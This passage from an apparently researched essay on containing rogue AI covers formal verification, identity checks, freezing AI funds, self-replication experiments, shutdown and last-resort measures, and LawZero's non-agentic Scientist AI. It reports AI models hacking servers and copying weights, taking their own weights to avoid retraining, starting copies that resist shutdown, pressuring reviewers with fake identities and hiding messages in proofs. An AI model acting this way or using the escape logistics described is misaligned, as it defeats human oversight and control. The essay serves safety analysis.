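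Developers have the same problem when they monitor their own staff and models. Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behavior by people and other AI systems. This would probably have shortened the week OpenAI needed in July. But it lets a misaligned monitor decide which warnings people see. A weaker, more trusted model could do the monitoring instead, but a stronger one might deceive it.

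Formal verification goes further, because it requires almost no trust in the model that writes the code. A programmer specifies precisely what a program must never do, such as read another program's memory. A model then writes the program and a mathematical proof that the program obeys this rule, and a small, simple checker confirms each step of the proof. If the checker accepts the proof, the program obeys the rule even if the model is hostile. Such proofs have long been too laborious for most software, but AI could do much of the work. Because a proof covers every possible input, even a more capable attacker could not find one that breaks the rule.

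The proof covers only what the rule states, so if the programmer forgot to prohibit something, a hostile model might notice first. Faulty chips can also undermine a correct program, which is why RAND includes verification of key hardware components in its SL5 measures. Many of the 38 ways to steal weights do not depend on a programming error. For example, an employee can take a bribe, or a guard can let a thief in. According to the AI Security Institute, as cited in a news report shared by Rep. Lieu's office, a Mythos model created fake online identities to pressure people into approving malicious code for an open-source project. If the reviewers had given in, the malicious code would have entered the project without any programming error.

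The case for defense is therefore strongest for the few systems that matter most. Developers could verify the software that guards their weights, and governments could pay to do the same for electricity grids and chip factories. Owners of large AI data centers should also be among the first to do this, since an AI trying to run more copies of itself needs their chips much more than it needs an office computer. The defenders of all these systems control the code and can accept slower updates in return for security.

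Most other computers will remain easier to break into for years. An AI could still steal from a small bank or disable a hospital to gain money or leverage, and verified data centers would not prevent this. In the long run defenders might catch up here too, because a program that nobody changes has a finite number of flaws, and each repair removes one. But companies keep adding code, much of it now written by AI, so defenders will catch up only if they check new software before using it and retire old software faster than they do today. The dangerous period is before they catch up, when models can already find flaws that almost nobody has repaired.

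## Finding and shutting down an AI system outside its developer's control

Many computers will stay easy to break into, so people also need a plan for an AI that runs a copy of itself on a machine its developer does not control. They would have to find and switch off copies faster than the AI could make new ones.

### What an AI needs to run on its own

Like a small internet company, an AI outside its developer's control would need machines with suitable chips, money to pay for them, and accounts with the companies that rent them out. It would also need upkeep, such as restarting programs that crash and moving when a server shuts down. Data center technicians replace worn-out hardware for every customer, and they wouldn't need to know that one customer is an AI.

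To make the accounts harder to get, Barnett and colleagues suggest strong identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and online work platforms such as Upwork, where an AI could earn money or hire people. Customers would have to show who they are, or at least that they are human. For example, a cloud company could require a video call with a passport holder before renting anyone more than eight chips.

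An AI could pay somebody to take the call, but it would have to find a willing person for each account, and investigators would then have someone to question. Work platforms could also limit what they pay to unverified accounts. If the limit were $500 a month, an AI would need almost 1,700 of these accounts to earn $10 million a year.

Companies could test their identity checks by phoning a random sample of verified customers. If one in fifty had never heard of the account in their name, the checks would be failing. Identity checks would shut out some honest people, such as refugees without passports. Nearly every provider would have to take part, because an AI could use any provider that didn't.

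### Freezing an AI's money

People have the most control over an AI's money when it is in a bank. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes how banks can identify customers, stop suspicious payments and freeze accounts. Cryptocurrency has no bank to do this. A large network of computers records who owns what, and nobody can stop a payment without controlling most of the network.

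Governments retain some control over cryptocurrency because they can require the exchanges that convert it to ordinary money to identify their customers. Companies that issue stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to an ordinary currency such as the dollar, can also freeze funds. But an AI could choose exchanges in countries that barely enforce the rules, and a new payment standard lets websites charge AI agents directly in stablecoins. If cloud companies start accepting such payments from anonymous customers, an AI could rent machines without dealing with a bank.

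AI agents have had mixed results with cryptocurrency. One called Terminal of Truths received a wallet containing a joke currency and promoted it until it was worth more than $1 million. An agent that Alibaba researchers were developing started mining cryptocurrency without instructions. But another agent tried to tip someone $100 and sent $450,000 by mistake, and a fourth lost $100,000 when an attacker tricked it into paying. No bank could reverse either payment. An AI that avoids banks gives up their protection against thieves and its own errors, so people who cannot freeze its money may still be able to take it.

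### Tests of self-replication

An AI that breaks into servers needs no accounts or money, at least at first. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could spread this way. They instructed an agent to break into a second server and set up a working copy of a model there. The agent had to find the server's security flaw, get the server's login details, copy the weights, install the necessary software and start the model. An attempt counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

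Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of its attempts to copy a model, excluding refusals. Opus 4.5 reached 16% that November, and Opus 4.6 reached 81% in February 2026. OpenAI's models went from 0% to 33% between August 2025 and March 2026. The weights of these models are not public, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B, whose weights anyone can download. The Qwen models copied themselves. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of attempts, and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B, which needs only one data-center chip, succeeded in 33%.

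Breaking into a server was often easier than leaving a working copy on it. Opus 4.5 took full control of the server in all 37 attempts but left a working copy in only six. The difficulty of copying gave little lasting protection, because Opus 4.6 overcame most of it three months later.

Copies can also make further copies. In one experiment, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada and left it alone. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy broke into a server in Finland, and the copy there broke into one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. This run was unusual. In simulated chains with Qwen3.5-122B, the second and third steps succeeded only 9% and 6% of the time.

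The servers were much easier to attack than most real ones. Each had a single simple flaw, easily accessible login details and no defensive software, and the agent was given the address. An AI acting on its own would have to find poorly protected servers with suitable chips, which Air and colleagues consider the likely main obstacle. The success rates are also higher because they exclude refusals. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 attempts, so it succeeded in only 15% of all attempts. But a misaligned AI trying to copy itself would not refuse.

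The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, seems more reassuring. It describes a large gap between laboratory demonstrations and a robust ability to persist, and says current models cannot reliably pass the identity checks for renting cloud servers. But the test results it shows are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are much older than Opus 4.6. Identity checks also stop only an AI that tries to rent servers, and the agents that Air and colleagues tested never had to open an account.

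AI systems' success rate in the UK AI Security Institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to Air and colleagues. The institute's RepliBench tests separately measure the skills self-replication requires, such as obtaining machines, getting the weights out and staying active. An AI that succeeds 60% of the time at each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time, unless it can retry.

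In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave agents access to a group of servers and told them to keep a service running. An automatic process kept shutting down parts of the service. To succeed, an agent had to start a separate copy that this process would not shut down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 70% of attempts, but 14 of the 21 model versions never did.

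One of these 14, Qwen2.5-32B, copied itself 70% of the time in an earlier experiment that Air and colleagues cite, in which it had direct access to the new machine. The two results are compatible because Liu and colleagues never told the agents to copy themselves, so their test also measured whether a model would work out that it needed a separate copy.

| Source | Release dates of models | Conditions | Result |
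|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 2023 to 2025 | Separate tests of each skill | Success rose from 5% to 60% |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2024 and early 2025 | Separate tests of each skill | Identity checks remained an obstacle |
| Liu and colleagues | 2024 and 2025 | Agent already had server access; no instruction to copy itself | 0% to 70%, mostly 0% |
| Air and colleagues | May 2025 to April 2026 | Agent had to break into an easy target; explicit instruction to copy | 0% to 81% |

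The most recent models therefore have much of the ability they would need, at least against easy targets. It is less clear whether they would use it unprompted. The institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication. But in another experiment that Air and colleagues cite, Claude 3 Opus took its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents which said that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% without those documents. People who cannot align an AI should not assume that it won't try to escape.

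### What $10 million a year would buy

An AI that rents its machines can grow only as fast as its income allows. At $2 an hour, a chip costs $17,520 a year, so $10 million rents about 570 chips for a year. Air and colleagues give a price of $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s, or $2.50 to $4 each, so the same money would rent 285 to 457. If the world has ten million such chips, at those prices the AI would have fewer than one in 20,000.

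This share would be negligible if the AI used it only for ordinary work, but the AI might use the chips to improve itself. Sixteen H100s need about two years for a training run of 10²⁴ operations, so 285 to 457 H100s could finish one in four to six weeks. A run the size of DeepSeek's V3 would take them 11 to 18 weeks. A better model might then earn more money and rent more chips. If the AI's resources doubled two more times each year than everyone else's, it would overcome a 20,000-to-1 disadvantage in about seven years. It could hardly stay hidden that long, since by the end it would be renting a large part of the world's chips.

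An AI could also recruit people. A tenth of its income would pay 20 people $50,000 a year each to open accounts, sign leases and install machines, and they might never learn that they worked for an AI. Marino and Juels point out that an AI could pay through smart contracts, programs on a cryptocurrency network that release money automatically when someone meets the conditions. The helpers would then not need to trust the AI to pay them. One helper inside a chip factory or a ministry might help it more than hundreds of chips would. Barnett and colleagues suggest publicity campaigns asking people not to cooperate with rogue AI, but these would do little to stop people who did not know they were doing so.

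### Detecting and locating the copies

Self-replication leaves traces, because an AI system copying itself has to transfer a large file, start the software that runs the model and use chips heavily, and it may scan the network for other servers. But AI companies transfer and run models every day, so defenders could easily mistake a copy for legitimate work. The agents in Air and colleagues' tests also transferred files in several ways and set up their copies differently, so no single rule would catch them all.

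Defenders have to remove copies quickly. The agents took 30 to 60 minutes to make a copy, whereas Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. If each copy attempts one break-in an hour and succeeds 6% of the time, it makes 240 attempts and about 14 new copies in ten days. The number of copies then shrinks only if defenders remove each one within about 17 hours, the average time it takes to make another. At a 33% success rate, they would have to remove each one within three hours.

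This calculation assumes that a copy always has another vulnerable server within reach. If a copy finds only one a month, defenders who remove each copy within ten days will be fast enough. Securing more servers therefore gives defenders more time. If the number of copies keeps growing while defenders remove the ones they find, the defenders are too slow or are missing some.

Defenders then have to locate the machines. They can trace a copy's internet address, or look for watermarks, hidden patterns that a developer can build into a model's text. But an AI can send its traffic through other people's computers, so the address may belong to a victim. Barnett and colleagues think that locating an AI could be very difficult or effectively impossible.

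Governments also need to know who is responsible for an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on exercises in which participants played a US National Security Council committee responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need, because it would shape how other countries responded. A government that mistook the AI's attack for another country's might retaliate against a country whose data centers the AI had broken into.

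### A few data centers or many private machines

If the AI is running only in a few known data centers, shutting it down is technically simple because the operators can disconnect the machines or cut their power. Other customers in the same building may lose service too, so it helps to know exactly which machines the AI is using. Defenders should also cut off all the copies at once if they can. In Liu and colleagues' test, some agents responded to a gradual shutdown by starting a separate copy, although they had only been told to keep a service running.

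Removing an AI from private machines is much harder. Thousands of owners in different countries would have to cooperate, and most would not know that their computer was involved. Suppose 10,000 copies are running and defenders remove 99.9% of them in a day. If the remaining ten double in number every day, there will be more than 10,000 again after ten days. Barnett and colleagues consider it unclear whether anyone could shut down an AI that had spread this widely.

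The strongest models need several data-center chips, which few internet-connected servers have for now. But Qwen3.6-27B is small enough to run on a high-end home computer, and it still succeeded in a third of its attempts. As small models improve, the need for data-center chips will protect people less.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Planning a response makes sense for the first kind. For the second, Gruetzemacher recommends investing immediately in resilience, so that an AI has fewer systems it can attack.

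### Cleaning up and preventing a return

An AI remains on a machine's disk after the machine is switched off. Defenders also have to erase the weights and any backups, change every password the AI could have read, and check whether it altered other programs. If they miss an altered program, the AI may start again when the owner turns the computer back on.

Responders may also have to repair damage to systems the AI never touched. For example, an AI that disrupts electricity trading could cause failures in hospitals and factories. Barnett and colleagues recommend fail-safes in power grids, stock markets and supply chains to keep a failure in one part from spreading through the whole system.

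Defenders cannot completely remove an AI whose weights are public. In some of Air and colleagues' tests, the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from a public website instead of copying them from the first server. With such a model, defenders could only watch for new copies and keep repairing the flaws that let them spread. If copies reappear on servers that have already been cleaned, the defenders have probably missed a backup, a stolen password or a human helper.

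### Last-resort measures

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, examines what the United States could do against an AI that had spread worldwide and threatened humanity. It covers only measures that might work globally and that the country could take alone at short notice.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would send an electromagnetic pulse to the ground, which could induce damaging voltages in electronics. Strong pulses cover a fairly small area, so Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

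Nobody knows how many computers an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions would destroy. A metal building without windows reduces the pulse about tenfold, and large data centers may be well shielded. But the pulse could do massive damage to electricity networks, which people depend on at least as much as the AI does. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that using a pulse this way may not be viable. If people know where the AI is running, they can cut the power there with far less damage.

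Shutting down the internet would slow an AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate. But a shutdown could interrupt payments, emergency services, industrial controls and military communications. Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet.

- Companies that carry traffic between networks could stop directing it. The United States would need control of nearly all the largest ones, many of which are abroad, and a capable AI might find other routes.
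- The operators of the root servers, which help computers translate website names into numerical addresses, could turn them off. Nine of the 12 operators are American. But most lookups would keep working for about a day because other computers store copies of the records, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
- People could physically disconnect the network. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private connections would remain.

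None of these would remove the AI from the machines it already occupied. People would have to do that separately and organize the work without the internet.

Vermeer also discusses fighting the AI with other software. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the AI needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. He considers these ideas more promising than the others but highly speculative.

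A hunter AI could use whole data centers while the rogue AI had only stolen or rented machines, so people's lead in chips would help. But the hunter would have to break into computers and adapt to a capable opponent while still obeying people. If nobody can align AI, people could only hope to restrain the hunter, and Vermeer warns that the restraints might make it too weak to win. Digital vermin would not need to understand human aims, but they would have to change themselves as they spread, so people might not be able to remove them afterward.

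### Which preparations exist in 2026

The most developed preparations were made for other purposes. Banks identify customers and freeze accounts to stop money laundering, governments impose similar rules on many cryptocurrency exchanges, and some cloud companies check identities. Data center operators can already switch off their own machines. Preparations specific to AI include tests of self-replication and exercises such as RAND's.

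Most of the other measures are still proposals, including strict identity checks across all cloud companies and work platforms, and the off switch that Marino and Juels recommend for smart contracts created by AI agents. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues found no technical obstacle to installing off switches in data centers, but that does not mean anyone has installed them. They judged that monitoring of home computers did not yet have even a working prototype.

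AI companies have also reduced the role of self-replication in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer lists it as an ability that triggers the company's ASL-3 protections, and OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on it. Both changes came before Opus 4.6 achieved its 81% in tests published that May. A company that does not test for self-replication before release may not learn that its model can copy itself until an outsider finds a copy.

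Vermeer thinks governments would have better options if they coordinated before a crisis, because many local shutdowns could replace one destructive global measure. They could agree now on who may order a shutdown, what evidence a data center operator can demand, and who pays other customers for their losses. An operator in Brazil could then act on a warning from Japan within an hour. Without an agreement, the AI might move to another country while the operator's lawyers were still reading the request.

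## Doing the work with AI that is not an agent

People build agents because agents do useful work, but each agent is another system that someone may have to find and shut down. People would need fewer agents if non-agentic tools could do the same work. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2012 about whether such tools could keep up with agents and whether they would remain non-agentic.

### From tool AI to separate services

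Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for tools in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), using Google Maps as his example. The program calculates a good route and shows it to the driver, who can ask for another or ignore it. Karnofsky thought a far more capable AI could work the same way. A "tool AI" would calculate which action best serves a goal, as an agent does, but it would only report the result, and a person would decide what to do.

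Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools. A tool has to wait for a person to act on its advice, which is a serious handicap in areas like stock trading, where programs act within a fraction of a second. Branwen also expected agents to become more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own experiments, training examples and lines of reasoning can learn and reason better with the same chips than one that takes whatever people give it. If so, developers who rule out agency will have somewhat less intelligent systems.

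In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford, proposed an alternative to the single general agent. He expected advanced AI to consist of many separate services, each with a limited task, a limited budget and a stopping point. To design a bridge, one service might propose shapes, another calculate loads, and a third look for faults in those shapes. Together, such services could do nearly anything a general agent could, including research on better AI, without any of them pursuing a goal beyond its own task. Drexler allowed some services to be agents within narrow limits.

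But a person or another AI system has to combine the services. If an engineer reads the fault report and decides what to redesign, the work can go no faster than the engineer. If an AI system makes these decisions for months at a time, it is the general agent Drexler wanted to avoid. His proposal therefore works best for jobs that people can divide into pieces in advance, such as translating a thousand documents, and worst for jobs such as running a company, where each decision depends on what has just happened.

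### How Scientist AI is meant to work

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, leads the most developed attempt to design powerful AI that is not an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the design, called Scientist AI. One part, a model of the world, generates theories to explain the evidence, and another part uses these theories to answer questions with probabilities. If a doctor asked whether a drug would lower blood pressure, Scientist AI would give a probability and its reasons, but it would not order the drug or try to persuade anyone to take it.

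In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues treat agency as a combination of intelligence, available actions and preferences about outcomes. They want to build a highly intelligent system with few actions and, as far as possible, no preferences. They compare it to the laws of physics, which predict where an apple will fall regardless of who is sleeping under the tree.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a system would work. Developers would first attach a source to most statements in the training data. "The Sun revolves around the Earth" would become "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth", which is true even though Ptolemy was wrong. Only measurements, completed computations, proofs and the like would count as facts. The system would have to work out which of the other claims were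 true.

For example, suppose the AI starts with a 10% probability that a drug works, then reads ten websites that praise it. If the websites all copied one advertisement, the chance of seeing this praise might be 90% if the drug works and 80% if it doesn't. The AI would then raise its probability only to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.72), or about 11%, whereas an AI that imitated what people write would repeat the advertisement. A successful trial would raise the probability from 10% to 64% if such trials succeed 80% of the time with a working drug and 5% of the time with a useless one.

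This calculation follows Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities on evidence. Nobody can carry it out exactly for every possible statement, so developers would train a neural network, the predictor, to approximate it. A second component, the explainer, would suggest claims that bear on a question. Asked whether a bridge will survive a flood, the explainer might suggest that its foundations reach bedrock. If the predictor gives this claim a probability of 70%, and gives the bridge a 95% chance of surviving if the claim is true and 40% if it is false, the bridge's overall chance of surviving is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 40%, or 78.5%. An engineer can inspect these figures and object to any of them.

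The main safety measure is to train the predictor by rewarding it only for explaining a fixed set of past data, never for what happens after somebody uses its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. A weather program rewarded whenever a forecast pleased its users might learn to forecast too much sunshine, but one scored only against old weather records has no such incentive. The predictor also keeps no memory from one question to the next, so it could not simply remember a plan and continue it.

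Before releasing an answer, ordinary software would use the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm. If the chance of harm is 0.1% with the answer withheld and 1% with it released, the release raises the odds about tenfold. If the people in charge have set the limit at a threefold rise, the software withholds the answer.

### Why training might not produce a hidden agent

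A neural network that scores well on past data might still have acquired a goal. Bengio and colleagues try to show that this is very unlikely for goals that are both harmful and difficult to achieve. To pursue such a goal, the network would have to underestimate the danger of many different answers in a coordinated way. They argue that very few of the networks that fit the data equally well would do this by chance.

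Before training, some share of the predictors at each level of accuracy is dangerous. Let R be the largest such share, and C the largest factor by which training raises the share at any level. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. Suppose, for example, that a harmful plan requires 40 particular misjudgments, and that half of equally accurate predictors make each one, independently of the others. Then R is 1/2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Even if training made dangerous predictors a thousand times more common, the chance would be only about one in a billion.

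The argument depends on the proof's assumption that C is small. Consequence invariance is a reason to expect a small C, because training then never directly rewards a predictor for steering events. But one hidden cause could produce all 40 misjudgments. If the network learned a general habit of protecting itself, and that habit also helped it fit the data, training might strongly favor the habit. If C were a trillion, developers would learn almost nothing from the bound. Their best evidence would come from training many small predictors and counting how often such habits appear.

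The proof also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would expect from the data, so an honest predictor will miss a hazard if the data contain no sign of it. Bengio and colleagues leave out misuse, isolated mistakes, groups of interacting predictors, and agents that people build on top of the predictor.

### What LawZero had built by late 2026

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropists. Its published work so far is mostly theory. Even the 2026 paper gives no finished method for attaching sources, only a specification of what that step must achieve.

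LawZero's *Research*, a list of its work as of late November 2026, includes one experiment. Researchers disturbed the internal signals of other developers' models (Llama, Olmo and Qwen) as they processed a text, then asked the models which sentence the disturbance had affected. The models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn to distinguish a disturbance that developers sometimes use in training from one that developers sometimes add when running a model. This raises the possibility that a model could detect when it is in training and behave differently then. The experiment is useful for safety research, but it did not test Scientist AI.

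Nvidia donated computing power to LawZero in July 2026, which LawZero (2026) said would help it train and evaluate core components. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's enthusiastic November article, *How to keep AI in check?* The first is to be a guardrail that estimates the risk of harm from another AI's proposed action and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

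In an April 2026 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Bengio agreed that LawZero should begin with a "scrappy" version, which would probably lack the mathematical guarantees. LawZero could make this version by further training an existing model on data with sources attached. To get the guarantees, it would have to train a model from scratch. Bengio expects this to cost about as much as training any other model of the same size, which for a leading model is far more than LawZero can afford. His interviewer, Wiblin, mentioned critics who think Scientist AI may come too late to matter. They have a point, since in late 2026 LawZero was still preparing its first product while other companies were selling capable agents.

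### Narrow models and answers that people can check

People can use non-agentic tools now, without waiting for Scientist AI. Many existing models are limited to one science. A model that predicts the shapes of proteins contains no information about passwords, bank accounts or the people who use it, so it lacks most of what it would need to plan against them. Such a model also takes little computation to train, which would matter if computation were strictly limited. But it answers only one type of question. A biologist still has to decide which protein to study, and needs other tools or people to make a drug that binds to it.

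General predictors, such as the one LawZero wants to build, could help with those decisions, but people would have to trust their answers. People need less trust when they can check an answer themselves. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is correct, even if the numbers came from a hostile AI.

Mathematics offers the best large-scale example, because a small program can check formal proofs, as it does for verified software. Mathematicians often write these proofs in a language called Lean. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Lean can check a formal proof far faster than a mathematician can check a manuscript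 by hand. If each manuscript took a week, one person would need nearly 14 years to check all 722.

A person still has to read the definitions and the theorem, because an AI might define a word such as "prime" in an unusual way and then prove something trivial. But these may fill one page when the proof fills a thousand, so people can concentrate on that page. A correct proof might still be harmful. An AI that could choose among 1,024 equally valid proofs could hide a 10-bit message in its choice, perhaps for a later copy of itself to read. People could prevent this by deleting the proof after Lean has accepted it and keeping only the theorem.

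Few other fields can check answers as well as Lean checks proofs. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that checking a candidate solution in mathematics and program search takes almost no time or money, which is why AI systems that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have made progress on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. If an AI proposes a thousand drugs, a laboratory may be able to test ten, and somebody has to trust the AI's ranking of the other 990. Foreign policy advice is even harder to check, because nobody can rerun history to see whether different advice would have prevented a war.

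An untrusted AI's answers are safest to use on tasks where people can easily check them, but those are also the tasks where developers can most easily train agents by trial and error. On the tasks where human judgment matters most, people are least able to tell good advice from bad.

### How much people slow the work down

Suppose a job takes people 100 hours, and machines could do 90 hours of that work 50 times faster. The machines' part would take 1.8 hours and the people's part would still take 10, so the job would take 11.8 hours, about 8.5 times faster than with people alone. The people's part would make up 85% of that time. If the machines did 99% of the job, it would take 2.98 hours, about 34 times faster than with people alone.

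If machines do a share p of the job and work s times faster than people, the whole job goes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. The table compares tools, which leave part of the job to people, with agents that do all of it.

| Share of the job that machines do | Speedup if machines are 50 times faster | Speedup if machines are 500 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.5 | 9.8 |
| 99% | 34 | 83 |
| 100% | 50 | 500 |

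If machines work 50 times as fast as people, agents finish a job less than six times as fast as people who automate 90% of it, and only 1.5 times as fast as people who automate 99%. If machines work 500 times as fast, agents finish six times as fast as people who automate 99%. People who use tools have to keep reducing their own share of the work as machines get faster, or the agents' lead will grow.

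Automating 99% of the work instead of 90% could extend people's lead over a misaligned AI by several years. In the earlier growth example, people's 99-to-1 head start lasted 3.3 years against an AI that doubled its resources every four months. If growth were proportional to the speed of work, people who worked 1.5 times slower than the AI would double their resources every six months, and their lead would last 6.6 years. If they worked six times slower, it would last about 2.7 years.

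People can also add more workers. If ten people could divide the 10 hours equally, they would finish that part in an hour, and the whole job would take 2.8 hours instead of 11.8. Workers are one of the few advantages that humanity has in abundance. But adding them helps only with tasks that people can divide, such as reading ten inspection reports. Ten generals would probably not choose a battle plan any faster than one.

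Some delays affect agents as well. Suppose 30% of a research project is waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover, which no AI can hurry. If agents do the other 70% at 50 times human speed, the project goes 3.2 times faster. If people keep 5% of the work for themselves and give 65% to equally fast tools, it goes 2.8 times faster, so agents are only about 16% faster. Tools should therefore compete well in fields such as medicine and construction, and badly in fields where both the work and the checking happen inside a computer.

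Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that AI can be faster and more accurate when it works alone. Anthropic's automated system far outpaced people at finding ways around the company's safety filters, a task where a computer can test thousands of attempts without anyone approving each one. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested a medical model on 302 difficult published cases. The model's list of ten possible diagnoses included the right one 59% of the time, compared with 52% for doctors who could consult the model and 34% for doctors without help. The doctors who could consult the model rejected some of its correct suggestions.

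The study shows that a person's final decision can make a tool's answer worse. It doesn't show that agents outperform tools, because the model only answered questions. A hospital could avoid the loss by using the model's list unchanged, without giving the model goals or letting it treat anyone.

Programmers have had trouble keeping up with the code AI writes. In METR's 2025 experiment, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. They accepted fewer than half of its suggestions and spent time reviewing and correcting its code. Models have improved much since then, so the figure is out of date, but better models also write more code for people to read. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring programmers' work, reported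 in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025) that teams using a lot of AI merged 98% more changes and took 91% longer to review them. These teams may have differed from others in other ways, but the calculation does predict a backlog of reviews when only the machines speed up.

A backlog at least shows that people are still reading. It would be more worrying if the backlog disappeared although methods of checking had not improved. A reviewer who approves 500 changes in an eight-hour day spends less than a minute on each, so the AI is effectively making the decisions. Employers could watch for this by recording how long reviews take and inserting deliberate errors to see how many the reviewers catch.

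### Choosing experiments without an agent

Branwen claims that agents learn better because they choose their own experiments. Bengio replies that a good predictor can estimate how informative each possible experiment would be, and people can then choose which to run.

Suppose two theories are equally likely. Experiment A gives a positive result 90% of the time if the first theory is true and 10% of the time if the second is. For experiment B, the figures are 60% and 40%. Researchers measure the expected reduction in uncertainty in bits, where one bit would settle which theory is true. Experiment A gives about 0.53 bits and experiment B about 0.03, so A is roughly 18 times as informative. The predictor supplies the percentages, and researchers can do the remaining arithmetic on a calculator.

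This recovers much of what an agent gains by choosing experiments, as long as the experiments take days or weeks. It helps less with tasks such as using a website, where each click reveals what to click next and a learner may need millions of attempts. Bengio suggests training the predictor on recordings of what other agents did and what happened afterward. But somebody has to run those agents, and the recordings may leave out situations that matter for a new task. His method also doesn't fully answer Branwen's point about thinking, because something still has to choose which explanations the predictor considers, millions of times a day, and people can't make those choices for it.

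### How a tool becomes an agent

The simplest way to turn a predictor into an agent is to put it in a loop. A program lists possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve a goal, takes the best one, observes the result and repeats. A programmer could write a crude version in an afternoon, and the predictor doesn't need a goal of its own. Its owner might have promised to use it only for advice, but that promise wouldn't bind a thief who copied the weights.

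Bengio accepts this and wants to use it. After its guardrail, LawZero plans to build an agent that uses the predictor to judge whether an action would achieve the user's goal and whether it would be safe. But a program searching for effective actions can also find the predictor's mistakes. If the predictor wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000, and the program considers 100,000 harmful actions, about ten will pass. The program may then rank these ten above safe actions, because ignoring safety often makes an action more effective.

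His proposed remedy is to have the predictor also estimate how reliable its answers are, and to reject actions when it is unsure. He would also use one neural network for both choosing and judging actions, and train the two parts together, so that training never pushes the first toward actions that the second misjudges. This sounds sensible, but the published proof covers only the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as current research. A loop that someone else built around a stolen predictor would lack these protections anyway.

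Training can also make a model agentic. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) describes how developers first train a model to imitate human writing, much of which comes from people pursuing goals. They then use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to make behavior that earned a reward more likely. If the reward depends on finishing a long task, the model may learn that staying in operation and gaining control of resources help it do so. A company could therefore start with a model that answers questions, train it to complete week-long projects because customers want that, and end up with an agent without having decided to build one.

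The proponents of Scientist AI would avoid this training. They would let the predictor learn what agents do, but would not reward it for the effects of its own answers. Outsiders would find it hard to verify that a developer has kept to this rule. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that even their formal version of consequence invariance is difficult to test from a model's behavior. An inspector would need to see the training code and data. One warning sign would be that a developer compares several versions of a predictor and keeps the one whose users did best, since that selects for influence on the world even if each version learned only from old data.

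The explainer could also mislead the predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues do not require the explainer to be neutral, because the predictor evaluates its suggestions. This works against false arguments but less well against omissions. If the explainer's output omits a bridge's rusted cables, the predictor may not give the rust enough weight. Running several differently trained explainers would reduce this risk, unless they all omit the same things.

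### Predictions that change what they predict

A predictor can influence the world even if people never put it in a loop, because they act on its answers. Suppose a widely trusted AI publishes the chance that a bank will fail. If the forecast is 5%, depositors stay calm and the chance remains 5%. If it is 90%, they withdraw their money and the chance becomes 90%. Both forecasts are accurate, so if accuracy is the only requirement, the AI can give either one and thereby influence whether the bank survives.

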